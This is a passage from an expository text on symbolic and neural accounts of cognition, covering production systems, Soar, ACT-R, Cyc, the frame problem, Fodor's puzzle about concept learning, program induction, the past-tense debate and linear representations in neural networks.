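This method matters because blind search quickly becomes impossible. With ten options at every step, there are a million ways to take six steps. Newell and Simon concluded that intelligence consists largely of avoiding search. They also doubted that brute force would ever produce good chess, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. This success for explicit symbols was limited to chess.

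By 1969, George Ernst and Newell had applied GPS to eleven kinds of problem, including the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and simple calculus. A person had to supply much of the intelligence by choosing how to represent each problem's situations, listing the operations, and specifying which differences each operation reduced.

### Adding 47 and 38 with rules

Many later symbolic systems were production systems, which keep their knowledge as separate rules of the form "if this is the situation, do that". A working memory holds the current situation. The system finds a rule whose "if" part matches it, carries out the "then" part, and starts again. Whitehill (2013), in *Understanding ACT-R*, gives six rules for adding numbers of any length. In slightly adapted form, they are:

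- **Start.** If the goal is to add two numbers and no column is done, set the subgoal of working through the columns.
- **Next column.** If the subgoal is to work through the columns and there is another column to the left, set the subgoal of adding that column.
- **Write.** If the subgoal is to add a column and the total is below 10, write the total and drop the subgoal.
- **Carry.** If the subgoal is to add a column and the total is 10 or more, write its last digit, carry 1 to the next column and drop the subgoal.
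- **Columns done.** If the subgoal is to work through the columns and none are left, drop the subgoal.
- **Finish.** If the goal is to add two numbers and every column is done, drop the goal.

The system also needs to know sums of single digits, such as 7 + 8 = 15. It then adds 47 and 38 in seven steps:

| Step | In working memory | Matching rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal: add 47 and 38. No column done | Start | New subgoal: work through the columns |
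| 2 | Subgoal: work through the columns. Column 1 is next | Next column | New subgoal: add column 1 |
| 3 | Subgoal: add column 1. Digits 7 and 8, carry 0, total 15 | Carry | Writes 5 and carries 1 to column 2 |
| 4 | Subgoal: work through the columns. Column 2 is next, with carry 1 | Next column | New subgoal: add column 2 |
| 5 | Subgoal: add column 2. Digits 4 and 3, carry 1, total 8 | Write | Writes 8 |
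| 6 | Subgoal: work through the columns. None left | Columns done | Back to the main goal |
| 7 | Goal: add 47 and 38. Every column done | Finish | Answer: 85 |

No rule mentions 47 or 38, so the same six rules would add two fifty-digit numbers. If the Carry rule did not carry the 1, the system would answer 75, which is the kind of mistake children make. In 1978, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton showed that many wrong answers in school arithmetic come from following a faulty procedure consistently. This suggests that people do written arithmetic with something like separate rules. But arithmetic is a favourable case for the symbolic account, since teachers present it to children as rules for handling written symbols.

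### Soar and ACT-R

Six rules for addition describe only one skill. To model the mind as a whole, researchers in the 1980s began building cognitive architectures. In *Symbolic Architectures for Cognition*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird describe an architecture as the fixed structure within which all of a mind's thinking takes place. Knowledge of addition or chess can change, but the memories that hold it and the cycle of matching rules stay the same.

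Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird built the first version of Soar in 1982. As *Score* (2023) describes it, all the matching rules in Soar fire at once, adding information to working memory and suggesting possible actions. Soar then chooses one action and carries it out. If the rules do not settle what to do, Soar reaches an impasse and opens a new workspace, where it can plan, search its memory or break the problem into parts.

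Soar learns from impasses through a process called chunking. Suppose it needs to add 7 and 8 but has no rule that gives the answer. It might count up eight from seven to reach 15, then store a new rule: "if the goal is to add 7 and 8, the answer is 15". This rule prevents the same impasse next time. Chunking made symbolic machines faster without extra work by a programmer, though the new rules mostly record what the system could already work out.

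Soar could handle demanding work within a known field. In a 48-hour US military exercise in October 1997, a Soar program with more than 5,000 rules flew the simulated American fixed-wing aircraft. Its knowledge of tactics came from people who interviewed pilots and wrote the rules.

The psychologist John Anderson designed a rival architecture, ACT-R, to match the details of human performance. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes its separate modules for vision, hand movements, goals and memory. Each module makes only one item available to the rules at a time, such as one remembered fact. Only one rule fires in each cycle of about 50 milliseconds. The seven steps above would therefore take at least 0.35 seconds, plus the time to recall the sums and write the digits.

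ACT-R can predict recall times because every fact has an activation, a number that reflects how useful the fact is likely to be now. For fact *i*,

*A*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ + Σⱼ *W*ⱼ *S*ⱼᵢ  and  recall time = *F* e^(−*A*ᵢ)

*B*ᵢ rises each time someone uses the fact and falls as time passes. The sum measures how strongly the things the person is thinking about point to the fact. *W*ⱼ is the attention given to item *j*, and *S*ⱼᵢ is the strength of its link to the fact. That strength falls by the natural logarithm of the number of facts linked to the item. *F* converts the result into seconds.

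Anderson and Peter Pirolli tested these ideas in 1985 by asking people to recognise sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" over ten days of practice. Some people and places appeared in one sentence and others in three. The model gives each of the words "hippie", "in" and "park" a third of the attention. If the person and the place both appear in three sentences, activation is lower by ⅔ × ln 3, or about 0.73, than if each appears in one, and recall should take about 2.1 times as long. Recall time should also halve when someone has practised four times as much. The model's predictions correlated at 0.986 with the participants' times.

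That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because any model in which people get faster with practice and slower with more facts would probably fit these results quite well. Learning a whole job from instructions is a harder test. Anderson and colleagues trained 16 people to identify aircraft on a simulated naval radar screen. Over two days, the average number identified in six minutes rose from 12 to 30, out of a possible 32. An ACT-R model received the same instructions in simplified English. At first it recalled the instructions one by one and searched the screen for each menu item. With practice, it merged pairs of rules into single rules and remembered where things were. Its time for the last step fell from 1.74 to 0.30 seconds, and its improvement across the five parts of the task was close to the participants'.

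The researchers adjusted only two of the model's parameters to fit the results, so this is fairly strong evidence. But they assumed that the model never forgot an instruction. The theory has also been imprecise at times. Whitehill found that Anderson had defined activation in two conflicting ways.

ACT-R is also only partly symbolic. Its facts and rules are made of symbols, but continuous quantities determine which ones it uses and how quickly. Its success in matching human data therefore supports a mixture of the two accounts.

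### Cyc and the cost of common sense

Symbolic programs could be excellent in narrow fields. In a 1979 evaluation, outside experts judged 65% of the treatments recommended by MYCIN, a medical program, acceptable, compared with 62.5% for the best-rated of five Stanford specialists. But such programs were brittle, meaning they failed badly just outside their field. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat joked that a program for skin diseases might diagnose a rusty car with measles. It would make this mistake because it had no rule that cars don't catch diseases.

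Lenat thought the remedy was to write down the ordinary knowledge that people take for granted. In 1984 he started Cyc, which he expected to take ten years. People would enter facts and rules by hand until Cyc contained enough to learn more by reading. In one of his examples, a search for a picture of a happy person, Cyc could find a photograph labelled "a man watching his daughter take her first step" by reasoning that parents love their children, that a first step is a milestone, and that people are happy when someone they love reaches a milestone.

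Cyc never became able to learn mainly by reading. In a 2025 obituary for the project, Yuxi Liu estimated that it had grown to about 30 million statements and had taken 2,000 person-years and $200 million. It found paying customers, including a hospital that used it to help researchers search patient records. Lenat led the work until his death in 2023.

After people wrote a program's knowledge, they also had to keep it up to date. XCON, a program that chose the parts for customers' computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation, saved the company millions of dollars a year. In 1987, Elliot Soloway and colleagues reported that XCON had about 6,200 rules and that roughly half of them changed every year.

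Defenders of Cyc reply that symbolic programs were brittle because they had too little knowledge, and that no other method had given machines common sense either. The second point was reasonable for most of the project's life, but language models have made it out of date. A better defence is that Cyc can show every step of its reasoning. Cyc also handled contradictions well by dividing its knowledge into contexts, so that "vampires do not exist" and "Dracula is a vampire" could both be true in separate contexts. Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in 2023 that a system like Cyc could check what language models produce.

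### The frame problem

Even with complete knowledge of a situation, it can be hard to work out what happens next. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified this difficulty in 1969 and named it the frame problem. Suppose a robot knows that the door is open and that a cup is on the table, and has a rule that moving an object to a place puts it there. After moving the cup to a shelf, the robot can prove that the cup is on the shelf but not that the door is still open, because it has no rule that moving a cup doesn't affect doors.

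A programmer could add that rule, and another that moving a cup does not change the color of the walls. But with 50 actions and 100 facts that might change, there are 5,000 combinations, and nearly all of them need a rule that the action leaves the fact unchanged.

Researchers have largely solved this part of the problem. Some planning programs list what each action changes and assume everything else stays the same. In 1991, Raymond Reiter showed how to do something similar in logic, with one rule for each fact that can change. For example, the door is open after an action if the action opened it, or if it was already open and the action did not close it. The robot then needs 100 rules instead of thousands. These solutions work if someone can list in advance everything that affects each fact. That is realistic in a warehouse but harder in a kitchen, where moving a cup, for example, also moves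 the tea in it.

Philosophers usually use "the frame problem" to mean the broader problem of how a thinker finds the few relevant facts among everything it knows. In a 1984 story by Daniel Dennett, a robot must rescue its battery from a room with a bomb in it. The first robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, without considering that the bomb is on the wagon too. An improved robot tries to consider all the consequences of its actions, and the bomb explodes while it is still proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot runs out of time while sorting the consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones.

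Defenders can fairly reply that any intelligent system has to find what is relevant, whatever form its representations take, and that people often overlook things too. But the story shows why adding more facts to Cyc could not be enough. Unless the system has a good way to ignore irrelevant facts, each new fact gives it one more thing to consider. Hubert Dreyfus and Rodney Brooks drew a more radical conclusion, that much intelligent action needs no inner representation of the situation.

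### Which half of the hypothesis is in trouble?

This history bears mainly on the sufficiency claim, that a large enough symbol system *can* be organised to be intelligent. Symbolic machines could reason, plan and learn from their own reasoning, but nobody managed to give one enough knowledge for general intelligence. That failure doesn't strictly refute the claim. The claim is so broad that a generally intelligent language model would prove it correct, since language models run on ordinary computers, which are physical symbol systems. But Newell and Simon had in mind machines that reason with symbols for things like cups and doors. On that narrower reading, the record counts against their claim as a practical guide to building intelligent machines.

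The same failures are weak evidence against the claim that a general-purpose thinking machine needs symbols. It might need symbols and other things as well, just as a car needs wheels and an engine. Neural networks that succeed without anyone giving them symbols are a more serious challenge to that claim, but only if they don't develop symbols during training.

In *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*, Rosenbloom (2023) tried to repair both halves of the hypothesis. He built on a 2007 paper by Nils Nilsson, who defended it against several objections but accepted that symbol systems should include numerical processing. A symbolic machine can in principle do any numerical calculation, but doing so with rules is slow. One rule-based system took seven cycles to add 47 and 38, so it couldn't use such rules to compare the activations of thousands of memories within a single cycle.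 Rosenbloom therefore argues that a mind-like architecture needs numbers built in from the start.

His new hypothesis is that *hybrid* symbol systems are necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. To include neural networks, he reduces the definition of a symbol to an item that is distinct from other items and contains no smaller symbols. It need not stand for anything. A unit in a neural network then counts as a symbol, and its activation is a number attached to it.

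This definition rescues the hypothesis by making it much weaker. A spreadsheet is also a set of distinct places with numbers attached, and it is hard to think of a computing system that would not qualify. Calling each unit a symbol also does not help answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's question, which was whether the same JOHN appears in "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". Rosenbloom himself says he would need more evidence to settle whether neural networks have symbols in the traditional sense.

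He also noted that no neural network had yet mastered games like chess without an explicit search through possible moves. Within a year, in 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported a transformer that played online blitz chess at grandmaster level without searching. But it had learned from positions scored by Stockfish, a conventional chess program that searches.

### Adding language models to cognitive architectures

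Language models offer a way round the problem that Cyc failed to solve, because they have learned a great deal of everyday knowledge from text. James Kirk, Robert Wray and colleagues (2024) connected one to a Soar robot that was learning household tasks such as tidying a kitchen. The robot prompted the language model for several possible goals, such as where to put a dirty plate. It then checked whether it could interpret each suggestion and whether the objects mentioned were present, and prompted the model to repair the suggestions that failed. The robot completed between 77% and 94% of the tasks without human help, and all of them when a person could approve or reject its choices.

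Siyu Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on the decisions that an ACT-R model made in a simulated factory. The trained model made better decisions than language models that only reasoned step by step. Wray, Kirk and Laird (2025) pointed out that many AI agents built around language models had reinvented parts of older architectures, such as a repeated cycle of observing, deciding and acting, and separate memories for facts and past events. Other systems connect language models to proof checkers or have them write and run code.

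In Kirk and Wray's robot, the symbolic part keeps track of goals and rejects bad suggestions, while the neural network supplies the common sense that Lenat's team tried to write by hand. The robot's success is therefore evidence that explicit symbols are useful, but not that they are sufficient.

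## How could a language of thought learn new concepts?

Lenat's team had to type Cyc's concepts in by hand. Nobody programs concepts into children, yet they grow into adults with thousands of concepts, such as MORTGAGE, that newborns don't seem to have. If people think in an inner language, its vocabulary must come from somewhere, but Fodor argued that nobody could learn it.

### Fodor's puzzle

In a typical experiment on concept learning, participants see shapes that differ in size and colour, and the experimenter tells them which ones are "daxes". After enough examples, they realise that a dax is anything small or red. Fodor could think of only one way to do this. The participants must form hypotheses, such as "daxes are the small or red things", and check them against the examples. But this leads to a problem, which Deigan (2021), in *Don’t Trust Fodor’s Guide in Monte Carlo*, sets out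 roughly as follows:

1. To learn a concept by testing hypotheses, you have to consider a hypothesis that contains it.
2. If you consider that hypothesis, you are able to think thoughts that contain the concept.
3. If you are able to think such thoughts, you already have the concept.
4. Therefore, you cannot learn a concept by testing hypotheses.

On this view, the participants found out what "dax" means, but they had the concept SMALL OR RED all along.

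*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) explains that Fodor drew different conclusions from this at different times. In 1975 he argued that learning can never enable a mind to express something it could not express before. In 1981 he accepted that people might learn complex concepts by assembling them from simpler ones, but held that the concepts behind most single words have no parts and so would have to be innate, including, notoriously, CARBURETOR. By 2008 he thought that people could not learn even complex concepts, though he allowed that they might acquire concepts by some process other than learning.

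The argument also applies to neural networks. Training selects one setting of a network's weights from all the settings its design allows. So, as Rule and Piantadosi point out, training does not expand what the network could learn.

One part of Fodor's case is hard to deny, which *fodor on concepts* (2013), a blog post in his defence, states as "no induction without a hypothesis space". But a learner can have a range of possible hypotheses without having a list of them, just as someone who knows the alphabet can spell words they have never thought of. Deigan uses a related idea to reject step 2. Someone can do a thing by luck without having the ability to do it, as when a terrible golfer hits a hole-in-one thanks to a gust of wind. Many computational models of learning generate hypotheses partly at random. If minds do the same, a person could stumble on a hypothesis that they had no general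 ability to think of, and gain the concept when the evidence confirms it. That would avoid the circularity, but it leaves open what the hypotheses consist of.

### Concepts as short programs

Many cognitive scientists now work with a *probabilistic* language of thought, in which a new concept is a short program. Its building blocks are primitives, which are concepts with no simpler concepts inside them. In a 1996 model of word learning by Jeffrey Siskind, for example, a child who has CAUSE, GO and UP can build the concept LIFT:

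LIFT(*x*, *y*) = CAUSE(*x*, GO(*y*, UP))

In other words, *x* lifts *y* if *x* causes *y* to go up. Even a few primitives combine into a huge number of programs, so the learner needs a way to choose between them. These models use Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis *h* after seeing data *d*:

P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) P(*h*) / Σ P(*d* | *h*′) P(*h*′)

P(*h*) is the prior, the hypothesis's probability before the learner sees any data. The models usually give shorter programs a higher prior. P(*d* | *h*) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing this data if the hypothesis is true. Dividing by the sum over all the hypotheses makes their posterior probabilities add up to 1.

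Suppose that someone draws numbers between 1 and 100 according to a hidden rule, and that only two rules are possible. "Powers of two from 2 to 64" allows six numbers, and "even numbers" allows 50. Before seeing any numbers, the learner considers the even rule ten times likelier. The first number is 16. It had a 1 in 6 chance of coming up under the powers rule and a 1 in 50 chance under the even rule, so it favours powers of two by a factor of 50/6, or about 8.3. This is not quite enough to overcome the prior. But every further power of two multiplies the odds by 8.3 again:

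| Numbers so far | Likelihood ratio | Odds for powers of two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 to 10 |
| 16 | 8.3 | 1 to 1.2 |
| 16, 8 | 69 | 7 to 1 |
| 16, 8, 2 | 579 | 58 to 1 |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 4,823 | 482 to 1 |

All four numbers are both even and powers of two, so a learner who only eliminated false hypotheses could not choose between the two rules. But four even numbers picked at random are unlikely to all be powers of two, which is evidence for the powers-of-two rule. When Joshua Tenenbaum gave people a game like this in the late 1990s, they accepted many numbers after seeing 16 alone, but mostly powers of two after seeing all four.

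The prior matters too. The rule "2, 8, 16 or 64" allows only four numbers, so it makes the data about five times more likely than the powers rule does. This silly rule is still less probable overall, but only because a program that lists numbers is longer and so has a lower prior. If each extra symbol halves the prior, three extra symbols are enough to make the list less probable than the powers rule.

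According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers have used models of this kind to explain how people learn number concepts, social rules and taxonomies, among other things.

### Learning a letter from one example

People can often recognise a new kind of object after seeing it once. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) tested whether a program-learning model could do this with handwritten characters. They collected 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems, most of them unfamiliar to the participants.

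In their model, the concept of a character is a program for drawing it. The program builds strokes from short pen movements and specifies where each stroke begins, such as at the end of an earlier one. Each run adds small random variations, so one program can produce many versions of the same character. From 30 alphabets, the model learned which movements are common and how much people's drawings vary. Given a new character, it searched for programs that could have drawn it.

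In the main test, people and the model saw one example of a new character and had to pick out another example of it from 20 characters in the same alphabet. People chose wrongly 4.5% of the time and the model 3.3%. A neural network designed for this type of task had an error rate of 8.0%, and a more standard one 13.5%. When the researchers allowed the model only one stroke per character, its error rate rose to 14.0%. When the model learned from only five alphabets, its error rate was still about 4%, while the standard network's rose to more than 22%. In another test, judges tried to distinguish the model's drawings of a new character from people's, and were right only 52% of the time.

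These results are good evidence that a learner needs fewer examples if it represents the parts of a thing and how someone made it. But Lake and colleagues built in the idea that characters consist of pen strokes, so the model could not have learned what a bicycle is. They also gave the model recordings of the strokes in the 30 alphabets, while the networks had only the images. Since that comparison, neural networks have become much better at learning from one example, partly because researchers began to train them on many small learning tasks.

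### The cost of searching for programs

A bigger difficulty is finding the right program. In *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), a search must consider roughly *b*ᵈ programs, where *d* is the size of the program and *b* is the number of plausible functions at each step. With 20 functions at each step, there are 3.2 million programs of five steps, but about 4 × 10⁴¹ programs of 32 steps.

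DreamCoder is a system that reduces both numbers. It repeats three phases:

1. **Waking.** It searches for programs that solve a set of problems, each of which consists of a few examples.
2. **Abstraction.** It looks for code that its solutions have in common, and adds this to its library as a new function if doing so makes the library and solutions shorter overall. For example, "double every number in a list" and "subtract one from every number in a list" share the operation "do this to every item".
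3. **Dreaming.** It invents practice problems by running random programs from its library, and trains a neural network to predict which functions will solve a given problem.

The library makes programs shorter. It also adds functions to choose from, but this matters less, because even with 40 functions instead of 20, there are only about 100 million five-step programs. The network then narrows the choice. If it could rule out all but four functions at each step, only 1,024 of those programs would remain.

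Learning new functions made it much easier for DreamCoder to find a program that sorts a list of numbers. It first learned to pick out the items in a list that pass a test, then used this to find the largest item, and then the *n*th largest. With these functions, it found a sorting program of five function calls in less than ten minutes. The same program takes 32 calls in the functions it started with, and finding it by brute force would take over 10⁷² years.

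Ellis and colleagues also trained DreamCoder on 128 text-editing problems, such as turning "Alan Turing" into "A.T.", and tested it on 108 others. Given ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% of the test problems before training and 79.6% afterwards. In another experiment, it started with arithmetic and some general list functions, and was given numerical data for 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. It first built basic vector operations, then learned 93% of the laws and identities.

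People seem to reuse parts of earlier ideas too. *Seeking New Information With Old Questions*, a 2025 study, represented people's questions as programs and found that children and adults reuse and recombine concepts from questions they have already encountered.

Language models have since changed this field, because they can write far longer programs than DreamCoder could. DreamCoder had to train a network for each subject, whereas a language model has already learned from a vast amount of human code. In 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, in which language models suggest changes to a program and an automatic test scores the results. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969. Researchers have also used language models to search for programs that solve the ARC puzzles, which require inferring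 a rule from a few coloured grids. These systems make program search much more practical, but they are less informative about Fodor's puzzle than DreamCoder is, since their networks learned from text by people who already had the concepts.

### Building logic from two meaningless symbols

DreamCoder's first functions already had meanings, and so did Siskind's CAUSE and UP. Fodor could ask where those came from. Piantadosi (2020), in *The Computational Origin of Representation*, tries to do without meaningful primitives altogether. He uses combinatory logic, a notation from the early twentieth century that needs only two symbols, S and K. Each has a rule for rearranging whatever follows it:

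K *x* *y* → *x*

S *x* *y* *z* → (*x* *z*) (*y* *z*)

K keeps the first of two items and drops the second. S puts a copy of the third item after each of the other two. Neither symbol stands for anything, yet logicians have proved that combinations of S and K can carry out any computation that a computer can.

In one of Piantadosi's examples, TRUE is K K, FALSE is K, and NOT is S (S K S) (K K). To work out NOT FALSE, we write K after the string for NOT and apply the rules:

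1. By the rule for S, S (S K S) (K K) K becomes (S K S K) (K K K).
2. By the same rule, S K S K becomes K K (S K), which the rule for K reduces to K.
3. By the rule for K, K K K also becomes K.
4. This leaves K K, which is TRUE.

The string K K means TRUE only because of how it interacts with the strings for FALSE, NOT, AND and OR. Philosophers call this view of meaning conceptual role semantics.

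To learn a set of concepts, Piantadosi's program starts with facts such as "the successor of winter is spring", in which the words have no meaning yet. It searches for strings of S and K that reproduce all the facts, and favors those that finish quickly. Some of the results go beyond the original facts. From the order of the first few number words, the program found a string for "successor" that can produce new numbers without end. From facts about which magnetic poles attract each other, and the single fact that a new object attracts a negative pole, it inferred that the object was positive and would behave like the other positive ones. It also found strings for "if … else", repetition, and functions that call themselves.

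These were small problems, and the number of combinations to search probably grows exponentially with the number of words. A person also had to supply the facts as ready-made symbols, with no link to perception that could help fix what they meant. For example, winter, spring, summer and autumn follow each other in a circle, and so do north, east, south and west. If the program learned the two cycles separately, it could use the same four strings for both, and nothing in the strings would make them about seasons rather than directions.

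### Does this answer Fodor?

Piantadosi replies to Fodor that a language of thought needs innate rules of operation but no innate meanings. If he is right, a child could learn the concept NOT without already having it. The theory would then not require young infants to have NOT, and experiments have given conflicting results on whether they do.

However, Fodor's 1975 point still holds under this reply, because S and K could express every computable concept before any learning took place. Rule and Piantadosi accept this, and argue that people probably have no expressive power left to gain in principle. They compare the mind to a programming language such as Python, in which no program can increase what the language can express. But they argue that learning is still possible, because time and memory limit what people can think in practice. They also argue that having a concept is a matter of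 degree.

DreamCoder makes this reply persuasive. Its original functions could express sorting, but it would be strange to say that the system already had the concept when a brute-force search for it would have taken 10⁷² years. Fodor was therefore probably right that learning does not extend what a mind could express in principle, and wrong to conclude that people cannot learn concepts. Part of his puzzle remains, because nobody has written the program for CARBURETOR, and philosophers have managed to define few ordinary words in simpler terms. The handwriting model shows that a program can be more flexible than a definition, but its concepts are letters, which are much simpler than carburettors.

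### How much do the primitives matter?

The choice of primitives can decide what a learner concludes. Suppose the learner in the number game had no primitive for powers or multiplication, so the powers rule took 12 more symbols than before. If each symbol halves the prior, the rule would start out 4,096 times less likely. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, this learner would still favour even numbers by more than 8 to 1.

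With enough examples, the choice of primitives would stop mattering, because any general-purpose language can simulate any other with a fixed amount of extra code. The penalty for that code stays the same as the evidence grows. But the models are meant to explain how people learn from only a few examples, when the choice of primitives matters most.

Researchers can unintentionally build much of the answer into a model of concept learning. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (2023) uses combinatory logic to model how people work out the way one object changes another. Its starting terms include functions for counting an object's spots and stripes, which are the features that vary in the task. The researchers chose these terms for convenience and say that their method can add others, but a child has to discover which features matter.

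Starting from almost nothing avoids this problem but takes a lot of computation. When Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder only a minimal set of functions from 1959, it needed about a year of processor time to solve 20 beginners' programming exercises. They recommend building in more, as evolution seems to have done by giving infants some understanding of objects, other agents and space. In *Towards a universal language of concepts*, a survey first written in 2022, Parab (2026) treats it as an open question which concepts are primitive and which are learned.

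Experiments can help to show which primitives a language of thought has. People tend to find a concept easier to learn when its description is shorter, and that length depends on the language's primitives. For example, "small or red" is short in a language that has OR, but becomes "not both not small and not red" in one with only AND and NOT. Researchers can therefore write the same concepts in several candidate languages and test which language best predicts which concepts people find hard.

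## How does a neural network represent things?

Most neural networks represent a thing, such as a spaniel, as a pattern of activity across many units that are also used in other patterns. Cognitive scientists call this a distributed representation. Program-learning models instead build concepts from a set of primitives, which most neural networks don't have.

### A network with nine inputs

Suppose a network has nine input units, each either on (1) or off (0), and represents three animals like this:

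| Animal | Pattern over units 1–9 |
|---|---|
| Spaniel | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Poodle | 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Trout | 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 |

Training would normally determine the patterns, but here we can set them by hand. The two dogs share three of their four active units, and the trout shares none with either. A single output unit stands for "likes chicken", and all nine weights leading to it start at zero.

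To learn that spaniels like chicken, the network raises the weight from each of the spaniel's active units to 0.25. The output for the spaniel is now 4 × 0.25 = 1. The output for the poodle is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, although the network was never trained on poodles, and the output for the trout is 0. The more two animals' patterns overlap, the more knowledge about one carries over to the other.

Now suppose the poodle dislikes chicken. To correct the error, the network lowers each of the poodle's four weights by 0.75/4, or about 0.19. Its output falls to 0, but three of those weights also serve the spaniel, whose output drops from 1 to 0.44. If the network trains on the two dogs in turn, both answers are within 0.01 of correct after eight rounds. The shared weights end up at about 0.14 each, the spaniel's own weight at 0.57 and the poodle's own at −0.43, so the same few weights hold both a general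 tendency and an exception to it.

Damage to the network has gradual effects. If unit 1 had failed before the poodle lesson, the spaniel's output would have fallen from 1 to 0.75, which still counts as a yes. In a network where one unit stood for spaniels, losing that unit would erase the concept. Eliasmith and Bechtel see a similarity to people, whose performance also tends to decline gradually as they lose information. This is only modest evidence for the sub-symbolic account, because an engineer could protect a symbolic system by storing several copies of each symbol.

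### The past-tense dispute

English verbs also combine a general tendency with exceptions. Most form the past tense by adding "-ed", but some, such as "come" and "go", do not. Children often say "came" at first, then "comed", and later "came" again. The traditional explanation was that they memorise "came", discover a rule, apply it too widely, and finally learn its exceptions.

In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland built a network that went through similar stages without containing any rule. It had 460 input units for the sounds of a verb, 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense, and a weight from every input to every output. Each unit stood for a combination of features of three neighbouring sounds. For example, one unit was on for "came" because it has a vowel between two consonants made by blocking the mouth.

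The researchers first trained the network on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten rounds they added 410 more verbs, of which 334 were regular, and continued for 190 more rounds. When the new verbs were added, the network's output shifted toward forms like "comed", for the same reason the spaniel's output dropped in the example above. By the end it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. It usually added the right version of "-ed" to unfamiliar verbs, and it produced "wept" for "weep". Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that children need not learn any rules, and that a rule only describes what they do.

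The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince objected in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988) that sets of three-sound sequences cannot even distinguish all words. The Australian language Oykangand has the words *albal* ("straight") and *albalbal* ("ramrod straight"), which contain the same sequences. Words that sound alike, such as "slit" and "silt", can also have no sequences in common. The network could learn to reverse every word, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as it could learn to leave words unchanged, yet no human language forms words by reversal.

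Pinker and Prince also examined the network's output for 72 regular verbs absent from its training, and judged the output seriously wrong for 20 of them. It produced no clear past tense for "jump", and its past tense of "mail" was "membled". Finally, they argued that the stages came from the training schedule. The network started to produce "comed" exactly when the share of regular verbs in its training jumped from 20% to 80%. In the speech of the children they checked, that share stayed close to half throughout. They proposed that people store irregular forms in memory and use a rule for the rest.

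Several of these objections apply to how the 1986 model coded words, not to neural networks in general. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, tested a newer kind of network that reads a verb one sound at a time. They used 4,039 verbs and kept a fifth out of training. The network got about 99% of new regular verbs right. It produced no blends such as "ated", and all its mistakes on new irregular verbs added the regular ending, as in "throwed", which people also do. A rule-learning program got every new regular verb right but never preferred an irregular form, even for verbs it had been trained on.

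A network that forms past tenses accurately may not form them the way people do. In *Are we there yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) confirmed that the network was accurate on real verbs, then compared its answers with people's for invented verbs such as "scride", which might become "scrided", "scrode" or "scrid". They trained 20 copies that differed in their random starting weights or training list. For regular forms, the correlation with people's answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.56. They also treated 50 copies as 50 separate speakers, but the combined results still fit people's answers less well than an older rule-based model did.

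Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut found it unclear who had won the debate over the past tense. I think the later networks show that the past tense can be learned without built-in rules, but they do not show whether people use rules. It is also unclear how the networks produce the past tense. Kirov and Cotterell could not tell whether theirs had developed separate routes for regular and irregular verbs.

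### Are rules only approximations?

In 1988, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued more generally that much of thinking is a numerical process over units too fine-grained to have everyday meanings, and that symbolic rules describe this process only approximately. He compared these rules to Newton's laws, which work well for everyday objects even though physicists have a more exact theory. In the nine-input network after its first lesson, "dogs like chicken" is a fair summary, but we need the weights to explain why the answer is 1 for the spaniel and 0.75 for the poodle.

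This goes further than saying that networks are the hardware on which symbols run. As Pinker and Prince pointed out, a program that runs on circuits still describes exactly, not approximately, what the computer does. Smolensky accepted that people also follow explicit rules when they reason consciously, as beginners do with instructions. Pinker and Prince replied that the past-tense rule does not fit this division, because children apply it without being taught it and most speakers could not state it.

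If rules are approximations, people should depart from them in ways that a network would predict, and McClelland and Patterson argue that they do. Children acquire the regular past tense gradually, and its use depends on a verb's sound and meaning, whereas a uniform rule should apply to every verb alike. But a symbolic model can also predict that some regular forms will sound better than others. The older model that outperformed the networks on invented verbs does this by giving each of its many rules a confidence score. The evidence therefore counts against a single all-or-nothing rule more than against rules in general.

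### Features as directions

Researchers have to discover what the patterns of activation in a language model represent. Most start from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that each feature of the input corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A feature can be any property the network might represent, such as whether a text is about dogs or whether its tone is positive.

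The idea became popular because of word vectors. Suppose that "man" is at (1, 1), "woman" at (1, 3), "king" at (4, 1.2) and "queen" at (4, 3.1). Going from "man" to "woman" means adding (0, 2). Adding the same step to "king" gives (4, 3.2), very close to "queen", so the second number seems to represent gender. Real word vectors fit this pattern less closely. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set solved 75% of the analogies in an early test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

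Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, divide the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that the activations **x** are a sum of feature directions **a**ᵢ, each multiplied by the strength *z*ᵢ of its feature:

**x** = *z*₁**a**₁ + *z*₂**a**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**a**ₘ

The second is that a simple weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover each strength. Suppose two units represent "cat" by the direction (1, 0) and "happy" by (1, 1). A text with a cat strength of 0.9 and a happy strength of 0.5 produces the activations (1.4, 0.5). Subtracting the second number from the first gives 0.9, the strength of "cat", and the second number alone gives 0.5, the strength of "happy". The two directions are not at right angles, but the readings are still exact. (The sum does not record whether it is the cat that is happy, which is a separate problem.)

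### Storing more features than units

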